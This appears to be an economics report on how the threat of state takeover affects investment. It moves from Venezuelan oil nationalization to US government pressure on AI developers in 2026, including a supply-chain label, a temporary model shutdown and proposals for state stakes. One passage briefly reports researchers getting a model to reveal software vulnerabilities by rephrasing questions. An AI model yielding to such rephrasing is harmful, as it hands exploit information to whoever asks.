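Çakır Melek built a model of the Venezuelan oil industry to estimate what losing foreign experts cost. In the model, reserves are a form of capital that exploration adds to and pumping uses up. Foreign and local workers do different jobs, so they can only partly replace each other. Companies know from 1961 that nationalization will begin in 1968, bringing higher taxes and the loss of foreign staff. The model reproduces about 80% of the path of output per worker between 1961 and 1980, and the industry's long-run profits fall by 65%. If nationalization comes without warning, the damage is worse at first, but long-run profits fall by only 57%.

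On these figures, most of the loss comes from the takeover itself and a small part from the warning. But the model assumes that the foreign workers leave, and Çakır Melek had too little data to estimate how easily local workers could replace them. If replacement is easier in the model, output rises after the takeover and profits fall less.

Saudi Arabia's government took over the oil company Aramco gradually, reaching full control by 1980, but the former owners kept running the fields and foreigners still made up almost half the workforce. Saudi output rose by 167% between 1970 and 1980, while Venezuela's fell by more than 40%. Keeping the experts probably helped, but Saudi Arabia also had the cheap Persian Gulf oil that was drawing investment away from Venezuela.

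### Risky and safe countries compared

Deacon and Bohn looked for the same effects across many countries. The detailed figures here come from a 1997 version of their paper. Using 3,225 yearly observations of whole economies, they first estimated how investment varied with the type of government and the frequency of revolutions, assassinations and similar events, after allowing for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies, for example, invested more than monarchies, by 8.5% of national output. Deacon and Bohn then combined these political effects into a single index of how secure ownership is and tested whether it also predicted how countries used their oil and forests.

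Geology was the main difficulty in studying oil, because countries with more oil attract more drilling. The researchers inferred each country's geology from the share of its wells that struck oil, using data on 30 countries from 1957 to 1988. They also allowed for the price, depth and quality of the oil and for the country's size. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in security, roughly the gap between an average country and a fairly safe one.

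| Activity | Difference in the safer country |
|---|---|
| Wells drilled per year | 46% more |
| Oil pumped, as a share of known reserves | 25% more |
| Change in forest area over five years | 2.3 percentage points more favourable |

In the middle row, insecure owners do not pump oil faster. In the study's theory, the risk of losing a field has two opposite effects on pumping. It gives the owner a reason to sell the oil quickly, but it also discourages buying the pumps and pipelines needed to do so. The shortage of equipment seems to have the larger effect over the long run. Cutting down trees takes little equipment, so insecure owners do clear forests faster.

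Both effects may have occurred in Venezuela. Companies could pump quickly in the 1960s using wells and pipelines from the 1950s, and output fell after more than a decade of little new investment. The timing fits, but weak demand for fuel oil and falling tanker rates, which made distant oil cheaper, also hurt Venezuelan sales in 1971.

These estimates compare risky countries with safe ones, so they provide much less evidence about what happens when one country becomes riskier. Safe countries also tend to have better roads, courts and engineers, which could explain part of the difference. Deacon and Bohn report that the link between security and both drilling and pumping disappears when they compare each country only with itself over time, because the index hardly changes within most countries. When they examined pumping in 25 countries separately, security had a significant effect in only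 seven. In four of these, companies pumped faster when security was greater. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was unusually insecure and the index changed a lot, companies pumped faster when security fell, as the simple theory predicts.

The index also misses the kind of risk that mattered in Venezuela. It gives presidential democracies about the same score as military dictatorships, so Venezuela's rating would hardly have changed when the dictatorship fell in 1958, which is when the oil companies began to cut back. A stable, elected government raised their taxes and eventually took their fields. A general measure of political stability would be a similarly poor guide to the risk of a takeover for an AI developer in the United States.

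### How an AI developer's position differs

An oil company can stop investing and live off its existing wells for years. Venezuelan output was still growing in 1970, nine years after capital spending had fallen by more than 70%. An AI developer that cut the training of new models as deeply would probably lose its customers within a year or two, because a model's lead fades quickly. It therefore has less to gain from running down its assets. Data centres are more like oil wells, since they can keep earning for years after their owner stops building new ones.

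Oil companies could also move people and money to fields in other countries. Shell began shifting its operations out of Venezuela in the 1960s. An American AI developer would find it much harder to move abroad, but its researchers can join a competitor in the same city without the developer's consent. The oil companies' own decisions probably drove much of the early departure of experts from Venezuela, whereas an AI developer could start losing staff while it was still trying to expand.

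The triggers also differ. Venezuelan oil concessions had an end date, and elections and party rivalry brought the takeover forward. The companies could not have kept their fields longer by finding less oil, whereas an AI developer that expects a takeover at some capability threshold might delay it by slowing its research.

But cutting investment can also change what the state does. As Venezuela's share of world oil reserves and output declined in the late 1960s, the government was worried enough to offer the companies new service contracts. In 1971 it instead gave itself the power to regulate their drilling and exploration, backed by the threat of cancelling their concessions. Çakır Melek suggests that the companies' heavy pumping may have hastened the takeover, if it led the government to believe they were looting the country's oil. A government that saw AI as vital to national security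 might respond to a developer's slowdown by offering better terms or by taking closer control.

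## How AI developers behaved under US government pressure in 2026

The oil companies in Venezuela cut exploration in response to decrees, years before the state took over their fields. In 2026 the US government put comparable pressure on an AI developer for the first time, when Anthropic had disputes with the Pentagon and then with the Commerce Department. The government gained no shares in the company from either dispute, but both affected what its owners could earn on money they had already invested. The disputes therefore offer a first chance to see whether AI developers cut investment as the theory predicts.

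### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government usage policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

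In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop those two limits as well or lose the contract. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to force it to sell under the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that it is too important to do without. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth made the label official. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that his department ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

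This sequence fits the theory of hold-up well. Anthropic had already spent money on its models and on getting them onto classified networks, and the two sides had a working agreement, when the Pentagon asked for better terms. It wanted the right to decide how the military uses Claude, which is a residual control right, and it could press for that right without owning any of the company.

Mint reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. The label gave it more because it also restricts Anthropic's other customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Explained*, and all three companies also sell to the Pentagon. Most of that revenue was safe because the label applies only to military work. But a state can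 weaken a firm's outside option by making its other customers nervous, without touching the firm's assets.

The Pentagon had a similar complaint about Anthropic. It had built Claude into its systems, and Anthropic could decide through training what the model would refuse to do. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic's supply chain risk label, found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Each side could therefore hold up the other. The Pentagon responded by reducing its dependence on Anthropic, much as Hart's power plant avoids depending on one mine. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said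 it would use several suppliers.

### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one label. The law behind it concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and the court held that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and granted a permanent injunction.

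On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label 2–1. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivering it, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

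Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the label stands unless the court agrees to one. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

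National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use the label against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. In theory, developers that expect this will spend less on government versions of their models, because a customer that can rewrite the terms will capture more of the return.

### Two models switched off

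On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. It switched them off for everyone to be sure of complying. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and had reported this to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, but it also sells competing models. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic put the models back on sale.

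This case fits the definition of hold-up less closely, because the Commerce Department acted over a security concern and made no public demand for better terms. But the order had the same effect on the return on investment, because Anthropic had already paid to train the models and the government decided whether they could earn anything. The government took no shares and probably owed nothing for the delay. Having done this once, it can also credibly threaten to do it again in any later negotiation.

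The cost depends on how quickly a model loses its value. Suppose an order stops all sales for 18 days just after a model's release, and customers don't make up for the lost purchases later. The fraction of the model's value that the developer loses is

1 − e^(−(r + δ) × 18/365).

This is about 5% with a discount rate r of 0.10 and the decay rate δ of 1.0 assumed earlier for a trained model. It is about 14% with a decay rate of 3, the rate implied by GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's flagship. Under the basic model, developers would spend 10% to 26% less on training if they expected one such order for every new model. These figures are probably too high for Anthropic, since its customers could use its older models in the meantime.

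David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst whom Roytburg quotes, expected a "chilling effect" on research and suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. He predicted that the government would do the same thing again within about six weeks. Anthropic did not hesitate for long and had released a successor, Fable 5.1, by the autumn. Its sales did not suffer much either. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in late May, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it at more than $65 billion in July.

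### Funding before and after

The table sets the government's actions beside the money that developers raised in the same months.

| 2026 | Government action | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| February | Threats against Anthropic; agencies told to stop using Claude | OpenAI: $110 billion |
| March | Supply-chain label | OpenAI: total reaches $122 billion |
| May | | Anthropic: $65 billion |
| June | Export restrictions on two models, later lifted | SpaceX, which owns xAI: $75 billion in its share offering |
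| September and October | Appeals court upholds the label | $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will lease |
| November | Government opposes a rehearing | Anthropic: $81.3 billion in its share offering; OpenAI: first $11 billion of a new round |

Anthropic raised more money after each dispute. Investors valued it at about $965 billion in May. At the November IPO price it was worth around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, though part of that increase is the cash it had just raised. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above its target range. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

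OpenAI had a harder time raising money in November, although neither order targeted it. Nairametrics reports that it first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $15–20 billion. By 6 November, investors had paid an instalment of about $11 billion and expected to pay the rest within weeks. The valuation was $1.25 trillion, still 47% higher than in March. Nairametrics attributes the lower target to investors' doubts about whether the industry can keep spending so much on infrastructure.

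Shares in other AI companies also fell that autumn. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) attributes this to worries about capital spending, weaker demand and returns, and does not mention a takeover. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). If fear of the government had been driving investors away, Anthropic should have suffered most, because it was in open conflict with the government. The comparison is rough, because the two companies differ in many other ways and a threat to the whole industry would frighten investors in both.

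Raising money is also different from investing it. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Cash can be put to any use, unlike a specific asset, so a company that feared hold-up might well build up a large reserve and wait. Spending and spending commitments are better evidence of whether developers held back.

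### Spending before and after

Anthropic's computing bill almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the share spent on training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. Hold-up theory predicts the opposite, that a developer threatened with a takeover would first cut research with distant returns.

Two things weaken this evidence. Anthropic buys most of its capacity at least a year ahead, so much of its spending in early 2026 reflects decisions made before the first threat. The estimate also combines long-term research, the training of models for quick release, and employees' everyday use of Claude, so a shift from long-term research to quick releases would not show up in it.

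Anthropic's future spending commitments are a better guide to what it expected after the disputes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining half, about $450 billion, runs from 2031 to 2045. Smalera notes that Anthropic expects to spend up to $175 billion more under arrangements with no fixed amount. Managers who thought they would probably lose the company by 2030 would have little reason to commit so much money for later years.

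However, these commitments expose shareholders to less takeover risk than their size suggests. If the state bought or seized Anthropic's shares, the company would still owe the rent under its new owner, but the old shareholders would lose only what they had put in. Renting for 20 years is therefore safer for them than paying for 20 years of capacity in advance. The commitments are riskier under the kind of pressure the government actually used in 2026, because an order that stops sales leaves the owners in place and the rent still due. Herrera and Kahn (2026) also point out in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can leave at little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

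### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, with about 94 pages of risks. It told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the label, and serious damage to its reputation however the disputes ended. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists further risks the company described, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in decisions on its employees' visas. Anthropic also said that it had supported political groups and expected to continue. This is consistent with the prediction that a threatened developer spends more on influence, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

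Porcaro said on 10 November that Anthropic's prospectus may leave out the risk of the government seizing control of the company. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the original filing. Perhaps Anthropic mentioned nationalization in general but not the route that concerns Porcaro, in which the government takes only the shares that carry control.

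The warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think these risks are. Companies list remote risks because investors can sue over an omission, and SpaceX also warned that worse relations with government agencies could harm its business. Investors who read Anthropic's warnings still paid more than the company had first asked for. Either they thought a costly takeover was unlikely, or they expected the state to pay for what it took.

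Share prices can't show whether investors saw a risk of a takeover. If they saw a 10% chance of one that paid shareholders half of the company's value, each share would be worth 5% less to them. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price and lost half of that gain by the end of the day, so a 5% discount would have been impossible to detect.

### Why rising spending proves little

Government pressure may have reduced developers' spending even though they spent more after every dispute. The theory predicts only that they will spend less than they would have without the threat. In the basic model, if the value of every AI system doubles, the best level of spending rises from 100 billion dollars to 400 billion. If the share the developer keeps also falls from 1 to 0.85, it spends 289 billion. Its spending almost triples, but is more than a quarter lower than it would have been without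 the threat.

Demand for Anthropic's products probably grew faster than that. The company earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes mostly to strong competing models and to customers' complaints about some of Anthropic's own models.

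Competition also discouraged firms from holding back. By early June Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In the threshold model, a firm that expects a rival to continue gains little by stopping short of the threshold, even if it believes a takeover will follow.

The events of 2026 were also milder than a takeover. The first dispute put less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue directly at risk, and the second lasted less than three weeks. Investors could reasonably expect the courts or the Takings Clause to protect most of their money if the government went further. The evidence therefore rules out a large and immediate retreat from AI investment, but not a cut of 10% or even 25%.

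### What a response would look like

A developer that feared a takeover would probably rent computing for shorter periods, even at a higher price. Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 don't appear to be an example, because it made them to meet unexpected demand and signed leases of five years or more in the same months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the purchases to the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million loss. Short leases would point to fear only if a developer chose them when cheaper long ones were available.

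Exit clauses would be stronger evidence, especially a right to cancel if the government stops the sale of a model or takes control of the tenant. The reported terms of Anthropic's largest contracts include no such clause.

The share of commitments that a developer can cancel is also worth tracking. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, about 20% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's earlier confidential prospectus was flexible. By early November, about 24% of $895.4 billion could be cancelled or depended on conditions. This looks like a small increase in flexibility, but the two totals use different reporting bases. The SpaceX contract could also account for more than half of the flexible part, and it was Elon Musk who wanted a way out of that contract.

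The theory's clearest prediction is about projects that pay off late, but almost no public information exists about them. Useful evidence would include the number of researchers working on ideas several years from use, the share of computing they receive, and the number of new sites a developer plans beyond its existing contracts. Figures from before and after 12 June would be most useful if they covered several developers, because only Anthropic faced the export order.

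Any slowdown at Anthropic would need careful interpretation, because the motive could be safety rather than fear of a takeover. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and on the day of the share listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. A developer that slowed down for safety would delay its most capable models and move people into safety research, much of which takes a long time to produce results. A developer that feared a takeover would do nearly the opposite, releasing models quickly while it still owned them and cutting research that would produce results only after it had lost control.

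## How the terms of a takeover change which spending suffers

The earlier ranking of cuts assumed that a state would take an AI developer's assets and pay for part of their value. The proposals of 2026 work differently, and each would give developers a reason to cut different spending. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the state to hold half the shares of every large AI company. Porcaro has described how the government could take voting rights but not profits. OpenAI has reportedly offered the state a 5% stake.

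### Half of every new share

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026, would tax companies in shares. It covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the centre-right American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over.

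American Action Forum says the tax would also apply to shares issued later, and the bill's text supports this. Whenever a covered company issues more shares, a second tax gives the state an equal number for nothing. This includes shares that employees receive as pay, even if the company promised them before the tax began. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, instead describes "a one-time 50% tax".

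The second tax would make new shares an expensive way to pay for a project. Suppose the state and private owners each hold half of a company worth $200 billion. A project costs $20 billion and will add $30 billion of value.

| How the company pays | Company's value afterwards ($bn) | Existing private owners' part ($bn) | Their gain or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares, with the state receiving an equal number | 230 | 95 | −5 |
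| New shares, with none for the state | 230 | 105 | +5 |
| Its own cash | 210 | 105 | +5 |
| Debt | 210 | 105 | +5 |

In the first row, private investors own half of the 230, or 115. The new investors need shares worth the 20 they paid, which leaves 95 for the existing owners, who had 100 before. If a company worth V sells new shares to spend K on a project that returns R dollars per dollar, its existing private owners end up with (V + RK)/2 − K. This is more than the V/2 they started with only if R is above 2. If the company uses cash or debt instead, they end up with (V + RK − K)/2 and gain whenever R is above 1, because the state's half of the company bears half of the cost. In the basic model, a company that relied on new shares would spend 25 instead of 100, while one that used cash or debt would still spend 100.

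This applies once the state holds its half. Before then, a developer that expected the bill to pass could still pay its cash out to its owners in full, so it would require a higher return on projects funded with cash. With a 30% chance of losing half of everything, a dollar of cash spent on a project has to return about $1.18 to match a dollar paid out as a dividend. A borrowed dollar still has to return only $1, since the debt also reduces the value of what the state would take. A large cash reserve is a sensible precaution against many kinds of hold-up, but under this bill it would increase what the owners stand to lose.

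### What lenders would pay for

Companies would therefore move from shares to debt, leases and retained profit, which suit some spending better than others. Lenders can repossess chips and buildings, but a failed research project leaves them with nothing to sell. Leasing would keep most of its advantage, even though the companies that own leased chips would probably count as AI companies. For example, the vehicle that leases Broadcom's chips to Anthropic is funded mostly by debt, so the tax would apply only to its small share component. Convertible notes would lose much of their appeal, because the company would owe the state matching shares when the notes converted.

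A developer with profits could still fund its own research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Younger developers depend much more on selling shares. A young developer whose receipts were approaching $200 million would also lose half its value by crossing that threshold. Its owners might do better to sell the company for cash to a larger developer that already paid the tax, which would leave fewer independent competitors.

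Stock pay would become more expensive as well. A dollar of salary costs the private owners 50 cents, because the state bears the other 50 through its shares, while a dollar's worth of new stock costs them the full dollar. Developers would probably switch to cash, which does less to keep researchers unless they have to stay to collect it.

The bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. No company with another line of business could hold the separated developer. Google could no longer fund its Gemini models with advertising profits, and on a strict reading, Google and Amazon could not keep their shares in Anthropic. The new Gemini company would need outside money just as selling shares to outside investors became expensive.

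Retained profit might not be available for long either. The bill authorizes the state's fund to pay out 5% of its market value each year, without requiring it to sell shares. The money would presumably come mostly from dividends, and a company that pays a dividend to the state has to pay one to its other owners too. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 5% dividend would be $75 billion a year, which is more than a full year of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. Congress could choose to spend less, but the fund's managers would choose as many directors as its shares entitled it to, and those directors could press for dividends instead of research.

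### Taking the votes and leaving the profits

Porcaro's proposal starts from the difference between owning a company and controlling it. In his toy example, where buying every share costs $200 million, the government could take control by seizing 51% for $102 million. At Anthropic, the government might need to seize only two kinds of share. Class T shares let a trust choose most of the board, and the founders' single Class F share decides most other votes (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). Neither class carries any right to the company's profits.

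Porcaro argues that a court would probably award some compensation for these shares, because control of Anthropic is valuable, but perhaps far less than the whole company is worth. The other shareholders might have a weak claim because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors are allowed to put its stated purpose ahead of profit. He expects lawsuits, thinks many engineers might leave, and says a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach.

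The shareholders would still be entitled to all the profits, but the state would decide how large those profits were. It could reserve chips for government work at cost, delay a model's release or give away a product that Anthropic would have sold. In Grossman and Hart's terms, it would have taken the residual control rights, which would let it claim most of the return without taking any dividends.

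In the earlier formula for an asset's kept share, the terms of a takeover affect m, the fraction of the remaining value that owners save. Under the Sanders bill, m would be 0.5 for every asset. After a seizure of the votes, it would depend on how the state ran the company. In the last column of the table, owners are assumed to keep 70% of later profits from chips and buildings, 50% from trained models, and 20% from research, because many researchers would leave. These values are guesses. The other inputs, including a takeover hazard of 0.15 a year, are the same as before.

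| Asset | State takes the assets and pays for most of the physical ones | State takes half of all shares | State takes only the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Buildings and power | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| A trained model | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Research that pays after three years | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

If the owners expected to lose half the shares without payment, they would cut spending on buildings much more than if they expected a seizure with fair payment. They would cut research slightly less than under such a seizure, because they would keep half of what it eventually earned. If they expected the state to take only the voting rights, they would again cut research most, and the size of the cut would depend on whether the staff stayed.

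Outside shareholders have little control to lose, however. They bought Anthropic's shares knowing that the founders and the trust would run the company. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to its ordinary voting shares, so investors don't seem to value votes much when they trust whoever is in charge. They might value votes more if a government were in charge. The founders, who approve the spending, have more control to lose. If they value deciding how Claude is used, a court award based on the price of their shares would not compensate them for losing that control.

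A cheap takeover is also more likely. If all of Anthropic's shares carried equal votes and those votes alone chose the board, a controlling 51% would cost about $714 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation Porcaro uses. That price would deter a government as well as compensate the owners, and concentrating control in two kinds of share removes much of the deterrent. Anthropic designed its structure partly to keep control away from people who might misuse it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, even if an outsider obtained the Class T shares, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But that purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a government could argue that its own plans fit it.

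The Sanders bill requires companies to hand over new shares in each class in proportion, so the state would presumably get half of Class T and half of Class F. The state could then block the founders but not overrule them. Joint ownership did well in the Munich experiment only because the second owner usually invested too, and the bill doesn't require the state to invest anything.

### Five percent as a hostage

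OpenAI's offer is much smaller. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Under his proposal, other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give stakes of the same size to a government fund. According to Tom's Hardware, the news came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The timing suggests OpenAI hoped for better treatment, although Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025.

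Williamson argued that a party can make its promises believable by giving a "hostage", something it would lose by breaking the deal. A state that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money if it damaged the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes a similar point, that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit a model's release. But a hostage normally comes from the party whose promise is in doubt. Here that party is the state, and its stake would come from OpenAI.

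The stake would also add little to what the state already has at risk. The federal corporate income tax takes 21% of profits, and 5% of the remaining 79% would raise the state's share to about 25%. In the earlier example based on Schnitzer's model, a project earns $100 billion a year, or $8 billion a year if the state seizes it. A state that receives $21 billion of the $100 billion refrains from seizing the project if its yearly discount factor is at least 0.86. If it receives $25 billion, the threshold falls to 0.82. The leader in the earlier example who had an 85% chance of still being in office a year later has about that discount factor, so a small stake could matter in a borderline case. It would not restrain a government that wanted an AI model for military reasons.

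There is better evidence that offers attract larger demands. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI. Two months later the Sanders bill cited that proposal, and a similar one from Anthropic, in its findings to support a 50% stake. By then Altman had discussed the idea with Sanders, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). President Trump, who regretted not asking Intel for more than 10%, told *TIME* that he would not nationalize the leading developers but "might" take stakes in them, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake.

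Intel's experience is less alarming. The government still held about 10% of the company in December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The administration has turned to other companies rather than demanding more of Intel, and Trump said in November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. But CBS News also reports that Intel agreed to its deal days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. A developer that watched this might conclude that the state can get a stake by threatening a company, even if the company hasn't offered one.

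A single 5% stake would hardly change investment. With m at 0.95, the kept share on every asset in the table would be at least 0.97. If the state also took 5% of every later share issue, a project funded by new shares would need to return about $1.05 per dollar. By the earlier estimate, a shutdown like the one in June costs a developer 5% to 14% of a new model's value, so a company that expected a shutdown for every model might gain by giving up 5% to prevent them. Preventing shutdowns would favour spending on models, which lose value quickly when the state delays them, over buildings, which do not. The gain depends on the state keeping its side of an informal bargain, and Axios reports that a formal one would probably need an act of Congress.

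### The dispute over state stakes

The main legal objection to the Sanders plan concerns the Takings Clause. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half of a company's stock is a confiscation whatever Congress calls it, since otherwise the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land. The post answers an article by Sanders and appeared before the bill, but the bill's voting rights and government directors strengthen the post's argument that the aim is control. The post concedes that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear.

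If investors expect the courts to agree, the bill should have little effect on spending. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 20% chance of surviving in court. The kept share is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.97, and spending falls by only 6%. The same post describes stakes that companies hand over under pressure as "less obviously unconstitutional". The Constitution may therefore protect investors most against the takeover that would cost them most, and much less against a series of smaller deals.

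The American Action Forum argues that state stakes "poison the well of innovation". It says money would go to companies with friends in government, and companies could use the state's directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also objects to a single shareholder owning half of every rival. The bill forbids the state to coordinate competitors, but the same commission would vote the shares in all of them, with the same goals. This concern has a clear economic basis, because a state that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain nothing when customers moved from one to the other, so its directors would have less reason to approve research meant mainly to win them. Some of that research may be wasteful or dangerous, so cutting it could be a benefit. The American Action Forum gives no data on this question.

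The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, defends the bill by arguing that the state already controls companies it doesn't own. It says the government put pressure on the broadcaster CBS without holding any of its shares and shut down Anthropic's Fable model, while Trump has interfered little with companies the state does own, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer. Hart and Moore's theory partly supports this argument, since state ownership need not reduce investment further when a developer already needs the state's permission to sell its models.

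But the state's power to withhold permission was much weaker in 2026 than ownership would be, because the June shutdown was brief and a court overturned one of the Pentagon's two labels. The People's Policy Project argues that ownership allows finer and faster control than regulation. That is a good reason for a government to want ownership and for an investor to fear it. Ownership would also give the state half of the returns, which an export order does not.

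A government that owns shares may also regulate badly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a referee should not have a stake in the teams. The People's Policy Project answers that critics accuse state owners both of regulating too little, to protect their profits, and of regulating too much, because they don't care about profits. It says the result depends on the officials in charge. That is a fair reply to critics who make both accusations, but it won't reassure a developer planning a data centre that will operate under several presidents.
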